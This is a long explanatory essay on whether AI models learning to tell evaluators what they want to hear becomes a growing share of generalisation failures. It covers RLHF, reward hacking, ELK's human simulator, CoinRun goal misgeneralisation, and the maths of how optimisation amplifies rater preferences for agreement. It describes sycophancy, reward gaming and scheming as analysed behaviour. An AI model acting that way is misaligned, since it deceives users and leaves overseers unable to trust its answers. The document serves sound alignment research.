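# Models that tell evaluators what they want to hear, and their share of long-term generalisation failures in AI training

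## How AI assistants are trained, and what it means for training to generalise

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it a small piece at a time. Companies train them in stages. In the later stages, an evaluator (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can earn high scores through an honest policy, which is to report what it takes to be true, or through an evaluator-pleasing policy, which is to give whatever answer the evaluator will probably approve. Evaluators make mistakes, but wherever they are right, the two policies earn the same scores.

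On one view, larger models and datasets will eliminate most of the other ways trained models fail in new situations but do little to stop them from telling evaluators what they want to hear. This behaviour would then make up a large share of the remaining failures. Judging this view requires some knowledge of how the training works and what it means for training to generalise.

### From predicting text to answering questions

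Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text in the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which is a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about the later stages of training, notes that a base model may well respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because one usually follows another in the text it learned from.

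Developers call all training after this stage post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that much later work adapted. The team started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The contractors made up most of these prompts, and the rest were requests that people had typed into OpenAI's system. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the example answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. This step gets a model to behave like an assistant, but imitation gives the model no way to do better than the people who wrote the examples.

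Next, the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. People cannot rank every answer a model produces during a long training run, so the team trained a separate model, called the reward model, on the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that predicts how much the contractors would like the answer.

In the final step, the model responds to new prompts (about 31,000 in this case), the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to look at the responses during this step. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

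Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training on approval can make a model considerably more honest. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists the narrow pool of labellers among the method's limits.

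Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper about detecting a model's training data, lists it as one of three standard ingredients of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The method trains the model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. (A later section covers the mathematics.) The training signal still comes from judgements that one answer is better than another.

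### Tests and AI graders in place of people

People do much less of the judging than they did in 2022. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of a modern model, which makes it a good example of what evaluators now consist of. Pretraining took about 47 days on their cluster and post-training about 9. For the preference stage of their reasoning model, the team collected two answers to each of 200,000 prompts, one from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a much weaker model of the same family with 0.6 billion. They then trained Olmo to favour the stronger model's answer, without anyone comparing the two.

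Reinforcement learning followed, on roughly 105,000 prompts, and the scoring depended on the task. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a score of 1 or 0. For code, it ran a set of tests. For prompts with explicit constraints, other programs checked whether the answer met them all. Ordinary conversation has no such definite check, so a language model read each answer and scored it between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison.

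Olmo writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. For example, if two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and the update makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight get the same score, every difference is zero, so the model can't learn from the group and the team discards it. Similarly, if an evaluator gives an honest answer and a merely convincing one the same score, training doesn't favour either.

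Programs have replaced fallible judges in some parts of training, but not all. For part of Olmo's coding data, models wrote both the tests and a solution to try them on. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests that it failed. This is a sensible way to clean up data, but it deletes correct tests when the solution is wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every current source of scores is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a checker that looks only at final answers will accept a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. *What Broke & Why* says that models used as judges can be "flattered, padded, and fooled".

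Training can tolerate a lot of scattered grading error. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of AI graders. Graders that agreed more closely with expensive reference judges did not consistently train better models. Cheap graders cut the cost of grading by about 99%, and the models trained with them scored, on average, within 1 to 3 points of those trained with the best grader tested. The result is less reassuring about mistakes that graders share, because the reference judges were also language models and the comparison would not have revealed an error common to the cheap and expensive ones.

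The largest commercial models still depend on this kind of scoring. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's training corpus includes preference data for reinforcement learning. OpenAI partly attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, according to the model's system card.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It happens because the score is only a proxy for what the designers want, and training hard on the score tends to expose the cases where the two differ. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless example. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI's models began putting goblins in their metaphors.

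### Generalisation, and two ways for it to fail

A model generalises when what it learned in training carries over to situations that training did not cover. InstructGPT's fine-tuning data contained very few instructions about code or in languages other than English, yet the model could summarise code on request and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It had learned something like following instructions in general.

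Even silly habits can carry over like this. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. When OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that setting, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI also reports that training beneficial behaviour in a single domain improved alignment in unrelated ones.

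A model can fail to generalise because it is unable to do the new task, or because it uses its ability for something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated these failures using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still ran the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same points in training as going for the coin.

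*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction between a system that acts incompetently in a new setting and one that competently advances a goal nobody intended. Evaluator-pleasing is a failure of the second kind, as when a model knows the right date but gives the one its evaluator expects. A model that invents a date because it doesn't know the right one lacks an ability. These failures are hard to tell apart from outside in language models because both produce a wrong answer, so any claim about evaluator-pleasing needs some evidence that the model could have done better.

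Varying the coin's position during training reduced the failure in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered across only the last fifth of each level learned to pursue coins anywhere.

### Four premises and a conclusion

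Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave the closest early version of this view in 2021 on Filan's podcast AXRP. He imagined a model whose picture of the world does not use human concepts. If asked about cats or people, its answers may reflect "when a human would say there is a cat or a person", which matches the truth only as long as the human sees correctly. He did not claim that this would account for a large share of generalisation failures. That stronger view depends on four premises, which the following sections test in turn.

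1. Training rewards what evaluators approve, and evaluators sometimes approve what is false.
2. Larger models do not grow out of the habit that results.
3. More varied training data does not remove it either.
4. Other generalisation failures do shrink as models and datasets grow.

Therefore the evaluator-pleasing habit is a growing share of the failures that are left.

Training rewards answers that evaluators approve of, so it matters how often evaluators make mistakes and whether those mistakes are predictable. A model learns little from a rater's random mistakes, but if a confident tone always misleads the rater, the model can learn to sound confident. Wang and colleagues already count sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, among the common results of training. Some tasks are much harder to judge than others. Christiano's examples range from an email, which a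 person can judge fairly well once the reply arrives, to an infrastructure bill, where he would find it very hard to say which of two drafts was better.

Scale could help or hurt, because a larger model should better understand both what its designers meant and what will get past the evaluator. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that if a system plans ahead using a reward model with a systematic bias, improving its understanding of the world may just make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A forum post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, adds that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps good values. Both sources offer arguments rather than measurements.

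Varying the levels fixed the failure in CoinRun because the game gave 10 points for the coin wherever it lay, so the new levels had correct scores. But if the same raters or the same AI judge score answers to a new batch of questions, they will repeat their systematic mistakes, and a model that has learned to anticipate them will still score just as well. The obvious response is to vary the evaluators too, so that they do not all make the same mistakes.

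Of the premises, people are most likely to accept the one about other failures without checking it. Christiano told Filan that he was more optimistic about tasks where humans can tell good results from bad, because he expected those problems to get easier as AI improved. The CoinRun results also support this premise, but CoinRun is a small game, and even in small games the problem was not always so easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and then let it appear in an increasingly large region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

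The conclusion concerns the share of failures that come from pleasing evaluators, which can rise even if those failures become no more common. Suppose a model has 5 failures of this kind and 100 of other kinds. If growth cuts the other kinds to 10 and the 5 remain, evaluator-pleasing goes from about 5% of the total to a third. The share also rises if evaluator-pleasing declines at a slower rate than the other failures, so the view is easier to defend than its premises suggest. But another kind of failure might be just as persistent. Scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to a long-term goal of its own, is an obvious candidate. If it persists too, evaluator-pleasing's share could keep growing for a while and never become large.

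## Two policies that fit the same feedback: being honest and pleasing the evaluator

In a series of blog posts in 2021, Christiano described what he called a naive strategy for getting an AI to tell people what it knows. Suppose a company trains one model both to do a job, such as making money on the stock market, and to answer questions about the world. The company trains the model to match people's answers to questions they can answer reliably. It hopes the model will answer other questions just as well, including ones nobody at the company could answer. If the model bought a stock because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. If it predicts the merger because the two companies' executives have been meeting, it should mention that too.

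This training might produce the honest policy, which Christiano called the intended policy, or it might produce a model that predicts what the labellers who wrote the training answers would say and gives that answer. Both models get the training questions right. Their answers differ on separating cases, which are questions the labellers would get wrong. In one of Christiano's examples, a model watches several days of video and predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. When asked about it, an honest model reports the blackmail, while a model that imitates the labellers leaves it out if they would have missed it.

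Changing the scoring method doesn't remove the problem. If raters or a reward model score the answers, the model can learn to predict which answer will score well. This more general habit is the evaluator-pleasing policy. Christiano called it the instrumental policy because the model answers well only as a means to a good score. A model can follow this policy without scheming, because it can pursue the score without planning to gain influence later. At the time, Christiano did not know whether this was a core difficulty of AI alignment or a fairly unimportant special case.

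### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the two policies more descriptive names in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

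Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor has to represent the tampering in some way to predict that footage correctly, so the information exists inside the model. Christiano and colleagues added a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They assumed its developers would train it on easy scenarios, in which people can see what happened.

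The intended reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which category it falls in. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone. The two reporters give the same answers in the easy scenarios, but when the vault contains a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

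Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as this kind of failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information to know that, which rules out ordinary ignorance. In the SmartVault example, the model's accurate prediction of the footage is good evidence that it knows about the tampering, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer to a history question comes with no such evidence that the chatbot knows the right answer.

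### Predictable errors in the scores

The strongest reason to expect a model to please its evaluator is that doing so can earn a higher score than honesty. Suppose an evaluator scores a model's answers to 10,000 questions and is right about 9,600 of them. It makes predictable errors on 300, such as always accepting a popular misconception, and random errors on the other 100.

An honest model that knows the answer to every question scores 96%, because it loses points wherever the evaluator is wrong. An evaluator-pleasing model with the same knowledge gives the popular misconception on the 300 questions where the evaluator believes it, and the true answer on the rest. It loses points only on the evaluator's random slips, so it scores 99% and training favours it over the honest model.

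Now suppose people use both models on harder questions, where the evaluator would be predictably wrong 40% of the time. The honest model answers all of them correctly, and the evaluator-pleasing model answers 60% correctly. Each model still follows the policy it followed in training, but the share of questions on which the two policies give different answers has risen from 3% to 40%.

| Policy | Score in training | True answers in training | True answers on harder questions |
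|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator-pleasing | 99% | 97% | 60% |

This example generously assumes that the model can spot every predictable error. Suppose it spots only 150 of the 300, and also wrongly predicts a mistake on 200 questions that the evaluator gets right. It then gains 150 points over the honest model and loses 200, for a score of 95.5%. Pleasing the evaluator scores higher than honesty only if the model predicts the evaluator's errors accurately enough. Christiano made the same point about weak models, but he expected honesty to lose this advantage by the time models reached human level.

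A model could also mix the two policies. If it pleased the evaluator on half of the separating cases and was honest on the rest, it would score 97.5% in training and be right on 80% of the harder questions. Real models may well do this, for instance by being honest about arithmetic and less honest about politics.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an introduction for general readers, suggests that one labelling error is enough to make training favour pleasing the evaluator over honesty. In its example, developers train a model to say that nothing happens when someone breaks a mirror, instead of predicting seven years of bad luck. If they mistakenly mark one false answer as right, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits every label, but the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

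This is logically correct, but training does not require a perfect fit. Christiano and colleagues argue that if training has some built-in tendency towards the honest reporter, that tendency will survive a few errors. As a rough guide, they say that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The evaluator in the example above makes 300 predictable errors in 10,000, far over that limit.

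Some labelling errors don't penalise honesty. Christiano described a labeller who counts the chairs in a room and misses a hidden one. The label is wrong, but an honest model that doesn't know about the hidden chair gives the same wrong number. So to keep honesty competitive, developers only need labels free of mistakes that the model itself could identify. Unfortunately, a more capable model can probably identify more mistakes.

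### Why perfect scores are not enough

Suppose the developers find the 300 predictable errors and remove those questions. The evaluator now marks 9,600 of the remaining 9,700 answers correct for each policy, so the two score the same. The 40-point gap on the harder questions remains, and the training data doesn't determine which model the developers will get.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They represent the situation as a cause-and-effect diagram that also marks what the AI and its developers can each observe. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone might ask it whether the sun was shining, which affects the measurements but was never observed by the developers. The developers can check an answer about temperature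 against the record, but they can't directly check the answer about sunshine.

According to the theorem, no training method that depends only on feedback about the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a method may instead produce an AI that simulates the evaluation. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can encourage honest answers under some conditions.

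The theorem rules out a guarantee against the bad outcome but doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. Similarly, as long as the coin was always at the right-hand end, no amount of correct scoring could guarantee that the CoinRun agents from the previous section would learn to go for the coin. When several policies fit the scores equally well, the outcome depends on which one training tends to find, so the disagreement is largely about which policy is simpler or easier to learn.

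### Reusing what the model knows about people

Christiano feared that pleasing the evaluator might be easier to learn than honesty, because a capable model already has most of the abilities it needs to do so. A model that trades stocks or plans a project has to predict what people will do and say, and it can use the same ability to predict the evaluator's reaction. Honesty may require a new ability to translate the model's picture of the world into language.

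He illustrated this with made-up numbers, treating each policy as a computer program and assuming that each extra bit of length halves the chance that training finds it. Both policies need the model's picture of the world, which takes a trillion bits. The honest policy needs another 10,000 bits to translate that picture into language, while the policy that pleases the evaluator needs only 1,000 to look up what a person would say. The difference of 9,000 bits is tiny next to a trillion, but it makes the honest policy less likely by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰.

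*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano, examined whether this gap is real. An honest model has to understand a question and connect it to what it knows. A mimicking model can treat the question as a string of characters and look up how a person would respond to that string. On its own, mimicry therefore looks much simpler. But any model of the world that includes people should already contain a lot of information about language, and the honest policy can reuse that information too. What matters is the extra cost of each policy once the model of the world is in place:

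*extra bits for honest translation ≤ extra bits for mimicry*

If this holds, honesty is at least as easy to learn as mimicry. According to the post, it is very plausible that reusing information about language closes the gap, but there are two situations in which it might not. A model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would leave no ready-made account of language to reuse. Or it might represent how people connect facts with words, including all their biases, and an honest policy that reused this account would copy the biases too. Even if the gap closes completely, honesty is only as easy to learn as mimicry, so something else is still needed to make training favour it.

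The reuse argument fits chatbots particularly well because pretraining already makes them good at predicting what a person would say next. Christiano had to assume that his stock-trading AI would need this ability for its job. But pretraining also teaches a chatbot a lot about what words mean, and an honest policy could use that knowledge.

### When the model's concepts differ from ours

Christiano also described how training could favour human imitation even if the model has no other reason to predict people. A model might sort plants into categories that don't include "tree", or track small moving parts without grouping them into objects. To say how many trees are in a garden, an honest model would then have to match its categories to ours, and the rules for doing so might be very complicated.

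A simpler way might be for the model to predict what a camera in the garden would show and then work out what a person watching the footage would believe. The model would need to know how people interpret what they see, but it wouldn't need a way to translate its own concepts into human ones.

The shortcut fails when the footage is misleading. Suppose one room has a cat in it, and another has no cat but a hacker has made the camera show one. The model represents the two rooms differently, and an honest translation keeps that difference. The shortcut converts both representations into the same footage, so it answers that there is a cat in both rooms.

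Christiano called parts of this argument shaky and did not claim that human thinking works like the simplified version he used. He, Cotra and Xu later made the problem the main focus of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, but they could not say whether it accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They also allowed that large language models might think mostly in human concepts. For assistants that learn mostly from human text, a mismatch in concepts therefore looks like the least pressing of Christiano's worries. It would be more serious for a system that learned mainly from cameras, sensors or biological measurements.

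### The case for honesty as the simpler habit

After about seven years of discussing alignment with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. This view is appealing partly because "Answer the question as well as you can" sounds like a simple rule. Also, since evaluators are usually right, a model that tries to please them has to work out the truth most of the time anyway, and then check whether they would disagree. Christiano himself thought it would be a bit less work for a model to skip that check and report what it had found.

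The saving may be small, though. Most questions have many honest answers, so even an honest model has to choose what to mention, how precise to be and which caveats to add. Those choices involve some thinking about the listener.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether developers could encourage honesty by penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs something like a dictionary. This seems to favour honesty, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size as AI improves, while the dictionary may keep growing. If the AI represented the world as atoms, for example, even "How many people are in the room?" would need a long translation. Eventually the human simulator would become the simpler program. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the example was unrealistic and that the dictionary could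 not grow forever, because the physical world has limited complexity.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has more trouble countering a related proposal, which penalises the time a reporter takes to answer. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so a direct translator may be able to look up the answer, while a human simulator has to work through what a person would infer. The report finds ways the proposal could fail, but cannot rule out that the right training data would give honesty a lasting advantage.

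So the optimists may be right about simplicity, but Christiano warned that even a small scoring advantage will eventually outweigh it in a large enough dataset. Suppose we reverse his made-up numbers, so that honesty is the simpler policy by 9,000 bits. If an honest model gives the approved falsehood a probability of only 1 in 32, while a pleasing model is nearly certain of it, each predictable error counts against honesty by 5 bits. Honesty then loses its lead after 1,800 such errors, or after 60,000 questions if the evaluator is predictably wrong on 3% of them.

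Neural network training only loosely resembles this calculation, and I would not put any weight on the figure of 60,000.

 

Honesty may have an advantage in training because it is the simpler policy, but that advantage is fixed. The number of evaluator errors that count against honesty grows with the dataset, as long as the same evaluator keeps making the same mistakes. More data of the same kind therefore shifts training towards pleasing the evaluator.

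### Pleasing the user and pleasing the evaluator

People who complain that a chatbot tells them what they want to hear usually mean user sycophancy, which includes undeserved praise as well as agreement. The user is also the evaluator when a company trains a model on its users' ratings. In other cases, the evaluator is a program that compares answers with a reference solution and gives no credit for agreeing with the user.

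Suppose a model calls every user's poem brilliant until raters begin to punish flattery. It is no longer sycophantic toward users, but if it stopped only because of the scores, it is still following the policy of pleasing the evaluator, and it would start praising every poem again if the raters' preferences changed back.

A model can even please its evaluator by annoying its users. If raters take bluntness as a sign of candour, the model may learn to find fault with everything. It might then respond to a sound business plan by listing weaknesses it has no reason to think are there, which is as dishonest as flattery.

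Honesty doesn't guarantee a true answer either. If a model's pretraining text repeated the wrong date for a battle many times, the model may take that date to be correct. It is then honest but wrong when it gives the date. Friedl and colleagues likewise treat honesty and truthfulness as separate properties. An evaluator who believes the same wrong date will approve the answer, but that doesn't make the model an evaluator-pleaser. Better information would correct this model, whereas an evaluator-pleasing model might already have the right date and still not give it.

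Tact isn't dishonest either. A model might tell a beginner, kindly and clearly, that their program has a security hole and how to fix it. The tone makes the news easier to take without changing it. But it would be dishonest to bury the problem under so much praise that the beginner missed it.

Still, nobody can tell from this one good answer which policy produced it. Raters who like kindness and accuracy would give it a high score, so an evaluator-pleasing model would write it too.

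For the same reason, a fall in flattery does not by itself show that a model has become more honest. If a company responds to complaints by training against flattery, flattery should fall under either policy. The two policies should differ on falsehoods that the new evaluators still approve. Suppose the evaluators dislike flattery but share a popular misconception about nutrition. A model that has become honest should correct the misconception if it knows better, while a model that has only learned what the evaluators now like should stop praising people's diets but keep repeating the misconception.

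### What tests of sycophancy measure

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from tests of sycophancy, and researchers do not agree on what the word means. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways that studies measure it. Some studies give the model a description of the user, such as their age and job, and check whether its answers shift to match. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, put misleading words in the question, or pair an image with a false statement about it. The fifth approach uses another language model as the judge.

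These tests can easily pick up behaviour other than sycophancy. A model that adapts its answer to a user's job may be personalising it sensibly. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be unstable, and Batzner and colleagues note that this test does not separate sycophancy from general problems with robustness. One research team switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper.

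Batzner and colleagues object mainly that sycophancy involves winning people's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the supposedly sycophantic answers. One study used human raters, but only to judge the model's overall performance. They recommend that researchers either measure human perceptions or use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

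This is a fair criticism of studies that claim to measure flattery, but asking people how an answer comes across would supply only part of the evidence needed to identify evaluator-pleasing. People can judge whether an answer seems fawning, but their judgments don't show whether the model knew a better answer or whether its evaluators would have rewarded the one it gave. When a model abandons a correct answer after "Are you sure?", it may have learned that raters like agreement, or it may have treated the question as evidence of a mistake. To tell these apart, researchers need to look at what the raters rewarded.

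## Why human preferences reward agreement

Developers have published some of the choices raters made, each recorded with the prompt, two or more answers and the answer the rater preferred. Researchers can use these records to test whether raters sometimes approve false answers and whether training rewards those answers. Raters may prefer agreement only slightly, so the model's tendency to agree also depends on how much training magnifies that preference.

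### From choices to scores

To turn raters' choices into rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher, raters should prefer it about 62% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Developers train the reward model to assign the rewards that make raters' recorded choices most probable. So if 62% of the time raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it, the reward model should learn to score the endorsement about 0.5 higher.

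The gap doesn't show why raters chose as they did. They may have shared the user's mistake, or they may have known better but found the correction rude, and the model gets the same reward in both cases.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high rewards, but developers usually also penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this trade-off, which has an exact formula:

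*new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(βr)*

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, which sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the penalty. At β = 0 the model is unchanged. As β grows, probability shifts towards the answers with the highest rewards.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model endorses it 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. The odds of endorsement are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If endorsement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.5β).

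| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers endorsing the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

Raters who favour agreement only 62% of the time can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees. By the same arithmetic, if raters preferred the correction 62% of the time, training at β = 4 would make the model more honest, cutting endorsement from 30% to about 5%.

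Real models can give many different answers, each with its own reward. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. Differentiating the formula shows how fast agreement changes as the pressure increases:

*d(average of A)/dβ = average of (A × r) − (average of A) × (average of r)*

The right-hand side is the covariance between agreement and reward over the answers the model gives at that level of β. Agreement rises with β exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when answers that agree get a higher average reward than the others. In the example, the covariance at β = 0 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.1, so raising β from 0 to 0.1 adds about one percentage point of agreement.

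Shapira and colleagues show that training increases agreement relative to the starting model exactly when agreement covaries positively with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation pressure. Under weak pressure, this is nearly equivalent to agreement covarying positively with r itself. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate e^(βr), so agreement can increase even if it covaries negatively with r, or decrease even if it covaries positively.

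For example, suppose 70% of the starting model's answers correct the user and get a reward of 0, 27% agree unpersuasively and get −1, and 3% agree persuasively and get 2. Agreement gets a lower average reward than correction, and at β = 0.5 it falls from 30% to 26% of answers. But at β = 2 it rises to 71%, and almost all of it is persuasive. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect training to make this model more honest.

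Training raises the rate of agreement with a false belief only slightly if the starting model rarely endorses it. With the same 0.5 advantage and β = 1, a starting rate of 1% rises only to 1.6%. Strong objections from raters also have a large effect on the average reward gap, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the odds. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison but only 5% of the time in the tenth, and the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, the average reward still slightly favours correction.

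Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, follows from the same formula. Rearranging it gives the reward gap between two answers in terms of how far training has moved their odds:

*r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × change in the log odds of A against B*

The method puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until it fits the raters' choices. In the example, with β = 4, the model best fits a 62% preference for agreement when it agrees 76% of the time. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the raters' bias.

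Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. In practice, reward models have errors of their own and training stops early, so the formulas predict the direction of the change better than its size.

### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 choices that raters had made between pairs of answers, taken from a dataset Anthropic had released for training helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

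Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. No single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. A 6-point advantage still matters under strong optimisation pressure. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at β = 4 would raise endorsement in the earlier example from 30% to 53%.

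Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for human preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. They sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one rated highest by the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. The selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant feedback towards what users liked. Some of this behaviour was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

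"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" includes a test of whether assistants correct a user's mistake when they can identify the right answer. The test used 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, but the prompts named the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often went along with the mistake, in one case treating John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath. The test doesn't show whether raters had rewarded this behaviour.

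### Agreement with true and false claims

An honest model agrees with a user who is right, so a general preference for agreeable answers is not necessarily a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. On a sample of 299 answers, the language model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

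They applied it to three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare models, and Community Alignment comes from annotators recruited in five countries to capture a range of values. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

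| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets comes from cases where agreement is appropriate, which seriously weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. But Chatbot Arena users preferred agreement most strongly in response to invalid claims about morals or relationships, where they should have resisted it.

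Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. A model that then agreed with false claims would be making the same kind of mistake as the CoinRun agents that learned to go right. It wouldn't be pleasing its evaluators, who might have penalised the answer if they had seen it. Adding false claims to the training data, with reliable corrections, should fix this error. Some sycophancy is therefore a failure that better data can remove, and counting all of it as evaluator-pleasing would overstate the share of failures that persist.

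Reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user in a similar minority of cases. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the rest, the same selection made agreement less common. The replies came from a model instructed to agree or disagree, so they may differ from what it would normally write, but the test does show that which kind of reply scores higher on average predicts whether optimisation makes agreement more or less common.

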